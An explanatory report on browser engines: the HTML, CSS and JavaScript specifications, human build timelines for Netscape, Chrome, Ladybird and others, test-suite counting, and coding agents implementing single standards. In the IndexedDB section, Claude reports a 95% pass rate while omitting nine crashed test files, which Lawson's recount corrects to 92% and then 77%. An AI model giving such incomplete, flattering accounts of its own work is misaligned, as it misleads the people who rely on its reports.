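# Can coding agents build HTML, CSS and JavaScript engines from the specifications, and how fast?

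## What does a browser engine have to implement?

A browser engine is the part of a web browser that turns the files a website sends into the page a person reads and clicks. It parses the markup, applies the styles, computes where everything goes, draws the result and connects the page to its scripts. A separate JavaScript engine, such as Chrome's V8, runs the scripts. Pages look much the same in Chrome, Firefox and Safari because all three follow the same web standards, which are public documents that define how the software must behave. Most of what has to be implemented is in the HTML Standard, the CSS specifications and ECMA-262, the specification of JavaScript (officially called ECMAScript).

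Anyone can read these documents, and the browser makers share very large sets of tests that check whether an engine follows them. Implementing them is therefore a natural trial for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and acts on the results in a loop. To write an HTML parser, an agent might read the relevant chapter, write some code, run the tests, read the failures and revise the code, repeating this for hours if needed. The software around the model, called its harness, provides the tools for this and starts its sessions. Early in 2026, the team behind Ladybird (2026), an independent browser funded by donations, used two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to translate part of its JavaScript engine into another programming language.

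### One small page, from download to pixels

Here is a complete web page:

```html
<!DOCTYPE html>
<style>
  div { display: inline-block }
  p { width: 50%; color: gray }
  p:hover { color: black }
</style>
<div><p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p></div>
<script>
  const p = document.querySelector("p");
  p.onclick = () => p.append(1 + "2");
</script>
```

The page shows the digits 12345 in gray, with 2 and 3 in bold and 3 and 4 in italics. A click adds "12" at the end. A browser has to handle a mistake in the markup, where the `b` and `i` tags close in the wrong order, and a detail in the styles that is easy to get wrong.

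The engine downloads the bytes and decodes them into characters. The HTML parser reads the characters and builds the DOM, the tree of objects through which scripts read and change a page. The file has no `html`, `head` or `body` tags, so the parser supplies all three. At the closing script tag it stops, and the JavaScript engine runs the script on a half-built tree. The stop is necessary because a script can call `document.write` to insert new markup at exactly that point. For this reason WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, the parsing chapter of the HTML Standard, makes tree building re-entrant: new tokens can go through it before it has finished with the old one. (WHATWG is the group, steered by the main browser makers, that maintains the HTML Standard.)

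Stopping the HTML parser for scripts is slow, so engines try to reduce the delay. While an external script blocks the main parser, Ladybird (2026) runs a second tokenizer that scans ahead in the HTML. Since March 2026, Ladybird (2026) has also parsed JavaScript source on background threads.

The engine then applies the CSS cascade. For each element, it gathers every rule whose selector matches, including the browser's default styles, and picks one value for each property. Broadly, it compares rules first by origin and importance, then by how specific their selectors are, then by their place in the file. `p:hover` is more specific than `p`, so the paragraph turns black when the mouse is over it. Layout then gives each element a box with a position and a size, and painting draws the boxes in a fixed order so that the right one is on top where they overlap.

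When the user clicks, the engine finds the element under the pointer and dispatches an event. The event travels down the tree from the top to the paragraph and back up, and any listener on the way runs. This page's listener adds text, so the engine has to redo style, layout and painting for the part of the page that changed.

| Step | Governing documents | Kept by |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetch Standard; HTTP | WHATWG; Internet Engineering Task Force |
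| Parsing | HTML Standard | WHATWG |
| DOM | DOM Standard | WHATWG |
| Running scripts | ECMA-262 | Ecma International |
| Cascade, layout, painting | CSS modules | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |
| Events | DOM Standard; UI Events | WHATWG; W3C |

The rows depend on one another. Browsers normally run scripts, style and layout in turn on a single thread, so a page freezes during a long script (Ladybird, October 2026 newsletter). If a script asks for an element's width, the engine must first finish any pending layout, or the answer will be out of date. *Interoperability in Our Terms* (Pennisi, 2026) describes sorting the web's conformance tests into a catalogue of over 700 features, whose specifications come from five standards bodies with five editorial styles. A single behaviour can also be split across several specifications. For example, a dedicated specification, the HTML Standard and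 the Fetch Standard each define part of what the browser does with "fetch metadata".

### ECMA-262: numbered steps

TC39, the Ecma committee in charge of JavaScript, writes ECMA-262 almost as a program. Take the `1 + "2"` in the click handler. In TC39's text the rule for `+` is a single line that hands both operands to an operation with the name EvaluateStringOrNumericBinaryExpression. Its first four steps evaluate the left side and then the right side, which yields the Number 1 and the String "2". The fifth step passes the two values, together with the operator, to another operation, and the work happens there:

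1. The operator is `+`, so convert each value to a primitive, meaning a plain value rather than an object. Both already are.
2. Check whether either value is a String. "2" is.
3. Convert both to Strings, which gives "1" and "2".
4. Return the two joined together: "12".

Subtraction skips the String branch and converts both operands to numbers, so `1 - "2"` gives −1. Most steps also have a question mark, which means "if this throws an exception, stop here and pass the exception on".

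An engineer can transcribe ECMA-262's algorithms nearly line by line. *Trusted JavaScript Language Environments with ESMeta* (Park, 2025) presents tools that use the regular patterns in those algorithms to extract an executable version of the language directly from the document. However, ECMA-262 leaves some behaviour "implementation-defined" even though websites depend on one particular result. Browser makers keep a separate folder of tests, web-platform-tests' *ECMAScript tests*, partly for those cases. Developers have also found bugs in ECMA-262 itself using engine262, a JavaScript engine that puts full compliance ahead of speed.

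The JavaScript standard has grown a great deal. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1998), the international edition of the first version, had 98 pages. In the 2023 edition, array and object literals are on page 260, and the whole built-in library comes after that. The chapter on expressions alone is now about 103,000 characters long.

The JavaScript standard also keeps changing. Ten years passed between the third edition and the fifth, but a new edition has come out every year since 2016. Ecma International (2026) approved the seventeenth on 30 June 2026, and the draft of the eighteenth, *ECMAScript® 2027 Language Specification* (Ecma International, 2026), was online by mid-August. The yearly additions are mostly modest. Those in the 2026 edition included a more precise way to sum numbers and a method that joins iterators.

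### HTML: a state machine that accepts anything

The HTML parsing chapter also describes a program, in this case a state machine. Its tokenizer, which splits the characters into tags and text, has 84 states. In the "data" state it passes text along. A `<` moves it to the "tag open" state, a letter then moves it to "tag name", and a `>` completes the tag and returns it to "data". The tree builder has 21 "insertion modes", such as "in body" and "in table", so the same tag can have different effects in different places. The rules cover incorrect pages as fully as correct ones. The standard allows a parser to stop at the first error, but browsers continue, and they should all build the same tree from the same malformed page.

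The mistake in the sample page, `<p>1<b>2<i>3</b>4</i>5</p>`, is the one people discuss most often, according to WHATWG. The parser keeps a stack of open elements and a list of active formatting elements, such as `b` and `i`, whose effect should continue. After the "3", the stack ends with `p`, `b`, `i`, and the formatting list holds `b` and `i`.

Then comes `</b>`, out of order. The parser runs a procedure known as the adoption agency algorithm. It looks for a block-like element that opened inside the `b` and is still open. There is none here, so it takes both `i` and `b` off the stack and only `b` off the formatting list. The tree so far stays as it is. The next character is "4". The formatting list still contains `i`, so the parser creates a second `i` element to hold the "4". The tag `</i>` closes that one, and "5" goes straight into the paragraph:

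```
p
  "1"
  b
    "2"
    i
      "3"
  i
    "4"
  "5"
```

The parser has turned one `i` in the file into two in the tree. If a paragraph had opened inside the `b`, the algorithm would also have had to move it out and clone the formatting inside it. A `<b>` directly inside a table ends up in front of the table, under a rule called "foster parenting", and WHATWG concedes that error handling in tables is "for historical reasons, especially strange". A programmer would be unlikely to guess these results from common sense, but old pages rely on them. Simon Pieters, an editor of the HTML Standard, writes in a book on Leanpub that Opera got rid of 20% of all its web compatibility bugs when it switched to the specified parser.

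*Parsing HTML documents*, one chapter of WHATWG's HTML Standard, is about 266,000 characters long, or roughly 40,000 words. WHATWG updates the standard in place instead of publishing editions. The chapter listed 23 insertion modes in April 2025 and 21 in August 2026.

### CSS: constraints in prose

The W3C's working group splits CSS into about a hundred modules, depending on how one counts drafts and successive levels. Some of the newer ones, such as flexbox, contain numbered layout algorithms. Much of the older core instead lists conditions that the finished layout must satisfy and leaves the method to the implementer, and in places it doesn't define the result.

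The sample page contains one of those places. Its `div` is an inline block, which shrinks to fit its contents, and its paragraph is set to 50% of the `div`'s width, so each width depends on the other. If the `div` has width *w* and has to fit the paragraph exactly, then *w* = *w*/2, and the only solution is zero. CSS 2.1, the base specification from 2011, explicitly leaves the layout undefined in this situation. Under a later module on sizing, the browser ignores the percentage while measuring the `div`, then applies it. If the five digits are 40 pixels wide, the `div` is 40 pixels wide and the paragraph 20, so the digits overflow the paragraph. An implementer with only the older document would have had to look at what other browsers do.

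These problems affect real sites. In January 2026 Ladybird (2026) fixed the top of Slack's home page by taking a percentage `max-width` into account when calculating an element's natural height. Presumably the engine had been measuring the text on lines that were too long, and so counted too few lines. For table column widths, CSS 2.1 even allows browsers to use a different algorithm from the one it describes.

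### The two conformance suites

A conformance suite is a shared set of tests that checks whether an implementation follows a specification. The suite for JavaScript is test262, and the suite for the rest of the browser is the Web Platform Tests (WPT). Chromium's *web-platform-tests* page describes WPT as the main suite on which all the browser engines collaborate. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, imports the tests into its own code and sends its changes back.

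A test262 test is a small JavaScript file. Searchfox (2009), a code search site, shows one that covers `new Object("" + 1)`. A comment block at the top gives the rule under test and a short description. The code then creates the object and makes a few assertions about it, for example that its type is "object" and that it equals "1". The test passes if the file runs to the end without an uncaught exception, and a failed assertion throws one. "Negative" tests must instead produce a particular error.

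The coverage is detailed. Searchfox lists 48 test files in the folder for the `+` operator. One file tests several cases of adding a Number to a String, as the sample page does, using both plain values and objects that wrap them. Others check that adding a BigInt to a Number throws an error, or that the left operand is evaluated first.

TC39's *Test262* page put the suite at over 50,000 files in May 2025, and TC39 does not consider its coverage complete. Other published totals are 52,898 tests, run by Ladybird in February 2026, and 56,610, counted by V8's test runner in a talk on Speaker Deck. TC39's *Interpreting Test262 Tests* requires an engine to run each file twice, once in JavaScript's ordinary mode and once in "strict" mode, which has tighter rules, unless a flag in the file exempts it. *test262 inside out*, by Bocoup, a consultancy that works on the suite, calls these runs "scenarios".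 Fifty thousand files can therefore produce close to a hundred thousand results, so a pass rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts files or runs.

WPT is more varied, because much of what it checks is visible or interactive. Some tests are scripts that use a common library, testharness.js. Others compare two pages that should look identical. Tests that need clicks or typing can use testdriver.js, which, according to Mozilla's *web-platform-tests* documentation, gives a test special privileges such as simulating user input. The parser tests are plain text. In one file on Searchfox, each entry has a piece of markup, the errors a parser should report and the tree it should build. The first input is `<b>1<i>2<p>3</b>4`, the harder version of the mistake in the sample page.

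One WPT file often contains many separate checks, called subtests, so a browser's score can depend heavily on whether files or subtests are counted. Kitesurf (2026), a young browser project that publishes its test log, ran 24 files containing 1,605 subtests. It passed every subtest in three of the files (12.5%) and 776 subtests overall (48%).

Servo, a browser engine that began at Mozilla, gives two figures on its *WPT Pass Rates* page because the pass rate depends on how tests are counted. The first is the average of the files' scores, where a file's score is the fraction of its subtests that pass. The second gives every test and subtest equal weight. If one file has no subtests and passes, and another passes 20 of its 100 subtests, the first method gives 60% and the second about 21%. The total number of subtests can also vary. A GitHub user complained that the public results site showed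 totals of 2,911 and 3,232 subtests for the same 174 tests.

The figure usually reported for a browser is the number of WPT subtests it passes. At the end of October 2026, Chrome passed 2,244,397, Firefox 2,189,315, Ladybird 2,184,722 and the preview version of Safari 2,172,990. WPT therefore has at least 2.24 million subtests, spread very unevenly across features. A feature with thousands of tiny checks counts for more in the total than one with a dozen, regardless of how much each matters to users.

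Tests can also be hard to assign to a feature. Pennisi found CSS counters tested in six places, and some tests are designed to exercise two features at once, so a failure could come from either one. The suites have also begun to merge. The *Test262 Harness Integration* documentation for web-platform-tests (WPT) describes running test262 files inside WPT, where each file counts as one test.

The web-platform-tests suite keeps growing while engines are being built. Its change log listed 24 changes in about eight hours in early December 2026. GitHub numbers the project's issues and pull requests (proposed changes) in one sequence. That sequence had reached at least 53,516 in the project's log on 2 July 2025 and at least 66,107 by 4 December 2026, an average of about 24 new items a day.

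Growth in WPT can make an engine seem to have improved more than it has. In October 2025, Ladybird (2025) reported 111,431 more passing subtests than the month before, but attributed most of the increase to an update that added 100,751 subtests to WPT. Comparing engines on the same day is therefore much safer than comparing counts from different months.

### Four meanings of "done"

"The agent built a browser" can describe very different things, and the word "done" needs splitting accordingly.

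The weakest requirement is that an engine *runs sample pages or programs*. A browser engine that displays the page above and responds to a click would meet it, as would a JavaScript interpreter that runs a few demonstration scripts. An engine can do this without implementing most of the standards, since the developer or the agent picks the samples.

The next claim is that it *passes most of the conformance suite*, which is the easiest of the four to measure and compare. In the October 2026 counts, Ladybird passed 97% as many WPT subtests as Chrome. Such a claim has to come with the suite's name, its date and the unit of counting, for the reasons above.

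An engine may also *work on the sites people visit*. Passing a test suite doesn't guarantee this, because a suite leaves a good deal out. Ladybird's developers report progress on sites separately from progress on the suite. In the month of the Slack repair, they also made the drawing tool diagrams.net usable by accepting an old browser-specific spelling of a CSS rule, and got TripAdvisor to load by correcting how message channels between scripts close. Such a fix may add only a handful of passes to a suite of two million tests, even though people could not use the site without it.

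Last, an engine may be *fast and safe enough for the public*. A browser constantly runs code from strangers, so a memory error in the engine can let an attacker take over the user's machine. By August 2026, Ladybird (2026) had close to two million WPT passes or more, but its developers were still extending its "exploit cage", a barrier against such attacks, to cover the memory that holds JavaScript objects. That month they also began to work on performance steadily rather than occasionally.

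A count of passed conformance tests barely reflects an engine's speed or safety. During October, Ladybird's WPT passes rose by less than 4%, while its score on Speedometer 2, a benchmark of web application speed, rose from 84 to 156. Part of that speed-up came from a new JIT compiler, which turns frequently run JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. The team had earlier decided against building one and had tuned its interpreter instead. It reversed that decision because doubling the interpreter's speed, which would itself take a huge effort, would only have cut a 300-millisecond freeze to 150 milliseconds, which a user still notices.

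## How long have human teams taken to build a browser engine?

Buntz (2026) reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that Netscape's first browser took about six months and the first version of Chrome about 29. The engineers' own accounts support both figures. Neither is much of a guide to building an engine today, because Netscape's browser had to implement very little and Chrome's developers started from a rendering engine that others had written. Ladybird is a better guide because its contributors wrote a new engine for the modern web, and the project has reported on its test results since the summer of 2024.

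### Netscape: six months, for a much smaller web

Netscape released version 1.0 of its browser a little over eight months after the company was founded. Marc Andreessen and Jim Clark incorporated the company on 4 April 1994 and flew to Illinois later that month to hire the programmers behind Mosaic, then the leading browser. In Internet History Podcast's *It Was 20 Years Ago Today* (2014), a collection of interviews with those programmers, Lou Montulli recalls finishing the code between the end of August and mid-September and gives the total as "about six months". That fits the release of the public beta on 13 October. Mosaic Communications (1994), as the company was then called, promised the final version for November, but it came out on 15 December, according to EBSCO's *Release of Netscape Navigator 1.0*.

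The team was small, with six original programmers according to Internet History Podcast. They wrote all the code anew, partly because the University of Illinois was threatening them over copyright, and an audit later cleared them of copying. But Mosaic had separate versions for Windows, Macintosh and Unix, so between them they had already written this kind of program three times. They also worked very long hours. Montulli describes working for about 20 hours, sleeping four or five at the office and then working another 20. If that was typical, his six months amounted to well over a year of ordinary working time.

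Their browser was also far smaller than a modern engine. Roselli (2014), in *20 Years Since Netscape Navigator 1.0*, notes that version 1.0 came before HTML tables, frames and JavaScript. CSS was only a proposal. Navigator 1.0 would have shown the digits in the previous section's sample page with their bold and italics, but it would also have printed the style rules and the script as ordinary text, because it didn't support the `<style>` and `<script>` tags.

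### Chrome: 29 months, with a borrowed engine

Google took 29 months to release a Windows beta of Chrome and 32 to release the first stable version, counting from April 2006. The team began work in 2006, according to Chromium Blog's *How we designed Chrome 10 years ago* (2018). *Inside Chrome* (MG, 2008), a blog post that reprints part of Steven Levy's report for *Wired*, dates the first conversations to the spring of that year, among Google engineers who had been improving Firefox. Gawker, citing *Wired*, reported that they had a prototype by June. *Google Chrome at 17* (Osmani, 2025), a history by a member of the Chrome team, dates the Windows beta to 2 September 2008 and the first stable version to December 2008.

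Chrome's developers did not write an HTML and CSS engine in those months. In *Chrome &lt;3s WebKit*, published days after the launch, the Chrome engineer Darin Fisher (2008) writes that the team knew from the start that it did not want to create another rendering engine, because web developers already had enough browsers to worry about. It chose WebKit, which Apple used in Safari and Google's Android engineers were already using. Apple had started from KHTML, an engine that volunteers on the Linux desktop project KDE began in the late 1990s. By the time Chrome came out, its parsing, styling and layout code had been in development for about ten years.

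The JavaScript engine, V8, was new. Google called Lars Bak, a Danish computer scientist, in September 2006, according to *chrome as ie killer* (2008), another reprint of Levy's report. Bak's small team gave itself four months to make JavaScript ten times faster. Google released V8 two years after the call. Bak had by then spent 20 years designing virtual machines, the programs that run code in languages such as Java. In TechRadar's *what's next for Google Chrome*, he credits those earlier systems and says his team had not designed everything from scratch.

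### QuickJS and Servo

A complete JavaScript engine can be much simpler than V8 if speed matters less. QuickJS, an interpreter written in C, has no JIT compiler and runs heavy scripts far more slowly than V8. Its developers were Charlie Gordon and Fabrice Bellard, who also created the video toolkit FFmpeg. The copyright notices in the code begin in 2017, and when QuickJS was released in July 2019, it already supported nearly all of that year's edition of the JavaScript standard. So two exceptional programmers needed about two years, and possibly less, since nothing shows that they worked on it full time.

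Servo's development has been much longer and more interrupted. Mozilla's researchers began it in 2012, mainly to find out whether an engine could spread layout and styling over many processor cores, rather than to ship a browser. They wrote it in Rust, a programming language that Mozilla was developing to prevent memory errors. Firefox adopted Servo's style engine in 2017 and later its drawing code. Mozilla laid off the Servo team in August 2020. The project moved to the Linux Foundation, but little happened until 2023, when Igalia, a Spanish open-source consultancy, put engineers on it again. Servo's first numbered release came in October 2025, 13 years after work began, and it still used Firefox's JavaScript engine.

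### Ladybird: from a hobby project to 90% of the tests

Andreas Kling had worked on WebKit at Apple and Nokia before he started an operating system, SerenityOS, in 2018. The system needed a way to show HTML. *Ladybird*, his 2022 announcement of the browser, dates the first commit (a recorded change to the code) of the HTML engine to 15 June 2019 and that of the JavaScript engine, LibJS, to 7 March 2020. He went full time in 2021, living on supporters' payments. In July 2022 he put a simple window around the engine so it would run on Linux. Two months later he was using it for most of his browser development, but he warned that far more websites failed than worked.

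Hundreds of people contributed in those years, mostly as volunteers. In June 2024 Kling separated the browser from SerenityOS, and in July he set up a nonprofit with Chris Wanstrath, a co-founder of GitHub, whose family gave it $1 million. Kling said there were four full-time engineers, with three more to come (Willison 2024, *1st July 2024*). Later gifts included $100,000 from Cloudflare in September 2025, as Ladybird reported, and $250,000 from the technology funder FUTO that December.

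Ladybird's contributors are a useful comparison for agents because they work directly from the specifications. According to W3C's *Ladybird*, the agenda of a conference session on the project, they implement each feature by following the specified algorithm step by step. They paste the specification's text into the code as comments and label code "AD-HOC" if no specification calls for it. The agenda also lists a goal of proving that building an engine takes far fewer than a hundred engineers.

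In September 2024, a little over five years after its first commit, Ladybird passed about 79% of WPT, while the major engines passed 95% to 97%. It crossed 90% in October 2025, the share Apple requires before it will consider a browser engine other than its own on iPhones. Ladybird's developers had made 90% their next target that February.

| Month | WPT subtests passed | Reported gain | Changes merged | Contributors |
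|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,629,296 | 63,699 | 454 | 55 |
| December 2024 | 1,739,336 | 123,181 | 325 | 54 |
| January 2025 | 1,763,289 | 24,898 | 242 | 33 |
| February 2025 | 1,773,799 | 9,836 | 281 | 35 |
| March 2025 | 1,782,048 | 8,249 | 285 | 47 |
| September 2025 | 1,853,367 | 13,405 | 207 | 40 |
| October 2025 | 1,964,649 | 111,431 | 217 | 43 |
| November 2025 | 1,972,556 | 7,497 | 215 | 34 |
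| December 2025 | 1,977,371 | 4,833 | 197 | 37 |

The reported gains don't always match the differences between the totals, probably because the test suite changed between runs. The team began using coding agents in early 2026, so the figures are a human baseline only up to about the end of 2025.

Ladybird's JavaScript engine reached the top of its test suite, test262, sooner. In January 2025, less than five years after Kling's first commit to it, Ladybird reported that the engine was ahead of all others on the suite, though it still had no JIT compiler.

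### Why the gains shrank

Two of the big jumps in the table came mainly from new tests. The 100,751 subtests added in October 2025 were mostly for WebAssembly, a compact format that lets browsers run programs written in languages such as C++. WebAssembly tests also accounted for most of the jump in December 2024, when Ladybird put the gain without them at 16,831. The engine's WebAssembly component had already reached 100% on the format's own test suite in July, so much of the December jump came from work that contributors had finished months earlier.

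Without October, the total rose by about 11,500 a month in 2025. In October 2024, Ladybird (2024) had gained 54,590, and in November 63,699.

Progress slowed mainly because test failures cluster. According to Ladybird, over 60% of the subtests in WPT in July 2024 concerned old Chinese, Japanese and Korean text encodings. A missing conversion table for one of these encodings can make thousands of subtests fail, and adding it fixes them all. The project offered a $300 bounty for part of that work. Developers fix the large clusters first, and Ladybird's developers had only just begun to see them, because the project started publishing WPT runs that July. By February 2025, Ladybird was describing the easy fixes as "exhausted".

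The many remaining failures have separate causes, and fixing some of them takes deep changes for little gain. In November 2025, Ladybird described a change that let contributors write the engine's built-in functions in JavaScript as well as C++. The change gained four test262 passes. Two months earlier, after much work on a newer way for scripts to set styles, most of the relevant WPT tests ran instead of crashing immediately, but the developers still had to make them pass.

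Contributors merged 454 changes in November 2024, gaining about 140 passes per change, and 197 in December 2025, gaining about 25 per change. The monthly gain fell to a thirteenth, mostly because each change brought fewer passes and partly because there were less than half as many changes.

Some of the later changes were not meant to raise the score. In March 2025, the Ladybird team spent a week in London ordering meals through the Uber Eats website and fixing whatever broke, until an order went through from search to delivery tracking. In December, the team cut the number of page objects leaked in a full test run from about 240 to about 25, turned on a disk cache and improved video playback.

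### Catching up and keeping up

An engine also has to keep up with the others, which can be too much even for a rich company. Microsoft made EdgeHTML by stripping old code out of Internet Explorer's engine and rewriting much of the rest, and shipped it with Windows 10 in July 2015. In December 2018 it announced that its Edge browser would switch to Chromium, and the rebuilt Edge came out in January 2020. Microsoft's stated reasons were better compatibility for users and less testing for web developers. It did not cite cost, but cost is hard to separate from compatibility. Developers tested their sites mainly in Chrome, so EdgeHTML had to match Chrome's behaviour, including parts that no standard required, and Chrome kept changing. Opera had also switched to Chromium in 2013, giving up Presto, its own engine, after ten years.

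According to the W3C session agenda, about 1,297 people a month committed changes to Chromium in 2024, compared with 417 for Firefox's engine, Gecko, 136 for WebKit, 53 for Ladybird and 27 for Servo. Chromium received about 13,000 commits a month and Ladybird 564. Chromium's figures somewhat overstate the work on its engine, because they cover the whole browser, including its interface and services.

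### What "years" can mean

Ladybird passed 90% of WPT six years and four months after its first commit and 16 months after its nonprofit opened. How long the work takes also depends on what counts as finished. In 2024 the project planned an alpha for developers in 2026, a beta in 2027 and a stable version for the public in 2028, nine years after the first commit. Late in 2026, Ladybird's *A truly independent web browser* still listed the alpha as "coming later this year".

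Calendar time also doesn't show how many people were working. Ladybird's paid labour to the end of 2025 was roughly 14 person-years, counting Kling's three and a half years before the nonprofit and seven engineers for a year and a half. Volunteers could easily have doubled or tripled that. An estimate from the size of the code is lower. Buntz quotes Software Improvement Group, a firm that rates code quality, as equating 3.16 million lines of Rust with about 110 person-years. At that rate, Ladybird's 314,000 lines of C++ in September 2024 would represent 11 person-years, and Chromium's 14.9 million lines about 520. But Chromium is 18 years old, and its 1,297 monthly committers would put in 520 person-years in under five months if they all worked on it full time. Line counts leave out code that people later replaced and most of the work of keeping an engine current.

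Build time also depends on how much existing code a team uses. Chrome's rendering engine took 29 months, or more than ten years if the work on KHTML and WebKit counts. Ladybird has no code from other browser engines, and until 2024 SerenityOS banned all outside code. Since Ladybird split from SerenityOS, its developers have used established libraries for jobs such as decoding video, encrypting connections and drawing. When they adopted Skia, a drawing library, in July 2024, rotated and skewed elements began to work without further effort. An agent allowed to use such libraries has a smaller job than Ladybird's contributors had in 2019.

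| Project | Starting point | People | Calendar time | State reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netscape Navigator | New code by the programmers of Mosaic | Six programmers at first | 6 months to the beta, 8 to version 1.0 (1994) | Text, images and links; no tables, CSS or JavaScript |
| Chrome | WebKit for rendering | A small group of Firefox developers at first | 29 months to the beta, 32 to the stable version (2006–2008) | A browser for the public, on Windows |
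| V8 | New code | A small team under Bak | 2 years (2006–2008) | Fast JavaScript engine, released with Chrome |
| QuickJS | New code | Two | About 2 years (2017–2019) | Nearly complete JavaScript, without a JIT compiler |
| Servo | New engine with Firefox's JavaScript engine | 27 committers a month in 2024 | 13 years to the first numbered release, with a long near-standstill (2012–2025) | Parts in use in Firefox; no browser for the public |
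| Ladybird | New engine; outside libraries since 2024 | Kling at first; 33 to 55 contributors in each month of the earlier table | 6 years 4 months to 90% of WPT (2019–2025) | 1,977,371 subtests at the end of 2025; no release |
| EdgeHTML | Internet Explorer's engine | A Microsoft team | 3 years 5 months from release to the decision to drop it (2015–2018) | Public use, then replacement by Chromium |

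## Can agents implement a single web standard?

Some of the standards in a browser engine are reasonable projects on their own, and by 2025 developers were giving them to agents one at a time. One small example is IndexedDB, the database that browsers provide so that websites can store data on the user's machine. In January 2026 Nolan Lawson, a web developer, gave Claude the IndexedDB specification and the matching Web Platform Tests, told it to pass 90% of them, and left it running overnight. By the next morning, the code passed 1,208 of the 1,272 tests it had targeted.

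In *Building a browser API in one shot*, Lawson (2026) gives his prompt, which asked for TypeScript code that would run in Node, a program that executes JavaScript outside a browser, and store its data in SQLite, an existing database library. The agent had to run the tests unmodified and keep a list of which ones passed. A short script then started a series of fresh sessions to work through the plan. The work took a few hours, and Lawson's main difficulty was restarting the script when Claude Code crashed. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 4,395 lines. Lawson estimates the cost at about $7, based on a rough share of his $100 monthly subscription.

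### One program, three pass rates

Claude reported passing 1,208 of 1,272 tests, or 95%, but it left out nine of its chosen test files, which had crashed. Lawson looked up how many tests the files should have run and counted the missing ones as failures, which lowered the pass rate to 92% (1,208 of 1,313).

Claude had also skipped some files from the start because it judged them unsuitable for Node, including a large and awkward group that checks each object's properties against the specification. So Lawson tried the code on a different selection of WPT files, the one used for fake-indexeddb, a library he helps to maintain that imitates IndexedDB in memory. Claude's code passed 1,279 of about 1,653 tests (a total inferred from the percentages he gives), or 77.4%, which Lawson rounds in a later post to "77% of the relevant Web Platform Tests". This selection had about 340 more tests than the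 92% count, but the code passed only 71 more.

The 77% pass rate is the most useful of the three results because Lawson could compare it with other implementations on the same tests. Chrome passed 99.9%, Firefox and Safari 90.6%, Ladybird 86.3%, and fake-indexeddb, which has had 15 contributors over about ten years, 82.8%. Lawson thinks an implementation largely works once it passes about 40%, since many of the tests cover corner cases. Claude's version took 2.5 times as long as fake-indexeddb to run the tests, partly because it stores data in SQLite rather than in memory.

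It is less clear how much Claude used the specification. Lawson noticed that Claude's code hardly refers to it, whereas Ladybird's and Servo's developers often quote it in their comments. Claude could see every test and was prompted to work on one or two at a time in each session, so it could have passed many of them by fixing one failure after another.

### JustHTML and its ports

In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, Emil Stenström describes spending a couple of months of spare time on an HTML parser in Python, using GitHub Copilot and several models. He chose HTML parsing for the experiment because thousands of tests already exist for it. The agents wrote all the code, while he reviewed it and made the larger design decisions. They measured their progress on html5lib-tests, a suite that browser makers also use.

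Stenström had the agents build the parser twice. A quick first draft passed under 1% of the tests. The agents raised that to about 30% and eventually to 100%, which he credits to the release of Claude Sonnet 3.7. But the parser was three times slower than html5lib, an older Python parser already considered slow. After finding html5ever, the parser that Servo's developers wrote in Rust, he discarded the first version and had the agents start again, consulting html5ever's code. They reached 100% again, and after a long round of tuning the parser was faster than html5lib. None of the other parsers he tried on the suite passed 90%. Stenström writes that he still doesn't know how to solve the problem of misnested tags himself.

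A parser can pass its test suite without following the whole HTML Standard. Stenström later had an agent delete the code that no test exercised, which cut the tree builder from 786 lines to 453 and made it faster. This may also have removed code for rules in the HTML Standard that the suite doesn't test. Stenström worried about this and had the agent write a program that generated broken pages. The parser processed three million of them without crashing, but this check would not detect a wrong tree.

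In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had Codex, running GPT-5.2, translate JustHTML from Python into JavaScript. He approved a plan, asked for a minimal version first, then told Codex to do the rest while he did other things (Willison, 2025, *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*).

| | JustHTML | Willison's JavaScript version |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Implementation, rewritten with html5ever as a guide | Port |
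| Input | html5lib-tests; html5ever's code for the rewrite | JustHTML's code; html5lib-tests |
| Time | A couple of months, off-hours | About 4 hours |
| Human part | Design, code review, many changes of direction | Eight prompts |
| Tokens | Not reported | 98.6 million in (97.1 million of them cached), 0.6 million out |
| Size | About 3,000 lines of Python | 9,000 lines of JavaScript |
| Tests | All passed (over 8,500) | 8,892 passed, 13 skipped |

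The tokens would have cost Willison $29.41 at OpenAI's list prices, but his $20 monthly subscription covered them. Lawson's $7 is also based on a subscription, so his run would probably have cost more at list prices.

Willison calls his own version "a straight port", since Codex had a finished program to translate. JustHTML is an implementation, but its released version is a rewrite that Willison (2025), in *JustHTML is a fascinating example of vibe engineering in action*, describes as a rough port of html5ever. Stenström's discarded version is better evidence that agents can implement the standard, because it reached 100% before he found html5ever.

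Other ports followed within days. Willison (2025) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy produced an OCaml version that passes the same suite, and Howells, in *Porting an HTML5 Parser to Swift*, describes going from a 0% to a 100% pass rate with Claude. All of them are slower than html5ever, the Rust original. In Howells's benchmark, which Willison (2025) quotes, html5ever took 303 milliseconds, the JavaScript version 1,035, the Swift version 1,313 and JustHTML 4,189.

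### Tests the agent cannot see

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides most of its tests from the agents, whereas Lawson's and Stenström's agents could run the tests that decided their scores. In each of its 22 tasks, an agent builds a program from a standard or similar document. The agent gets the documents, a fixed list of functions the program must provide and 10% of the tests. It can submit its program as often as it likes, but solves the task only if the program passes every hidden test. The agents had to write in MoonBit, a new programming language with few libraries, which makes it harder to reproduce existing code from memory.

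Three of the tasks are self-contained parts of a browser: a URL parser that follows WHATWG's standard, a program that reads WebAssembly files and checks that they are valid, and an HTML parser. The table gives the share of all visible and hidden tests passed, and the running time.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL parser (1,220 tests) | 87.0%, 1.1 hours | 100%, 1.2 hours | 91.1%, 1.2 hours | 100%, 19 minutes |
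| WebAssembly decoder and validator (800 tests) | 100%, 1.7 hours | 100%, 32 minutes | 100%, 2.1 hours | 100%, 46 minutes |
| HTML parser (8,221 tests) | 56.5%, 1.0 hour | 100%, 12.5 hours | 78.4%, 3.0 hours | 86.2%, 3.3 hours |

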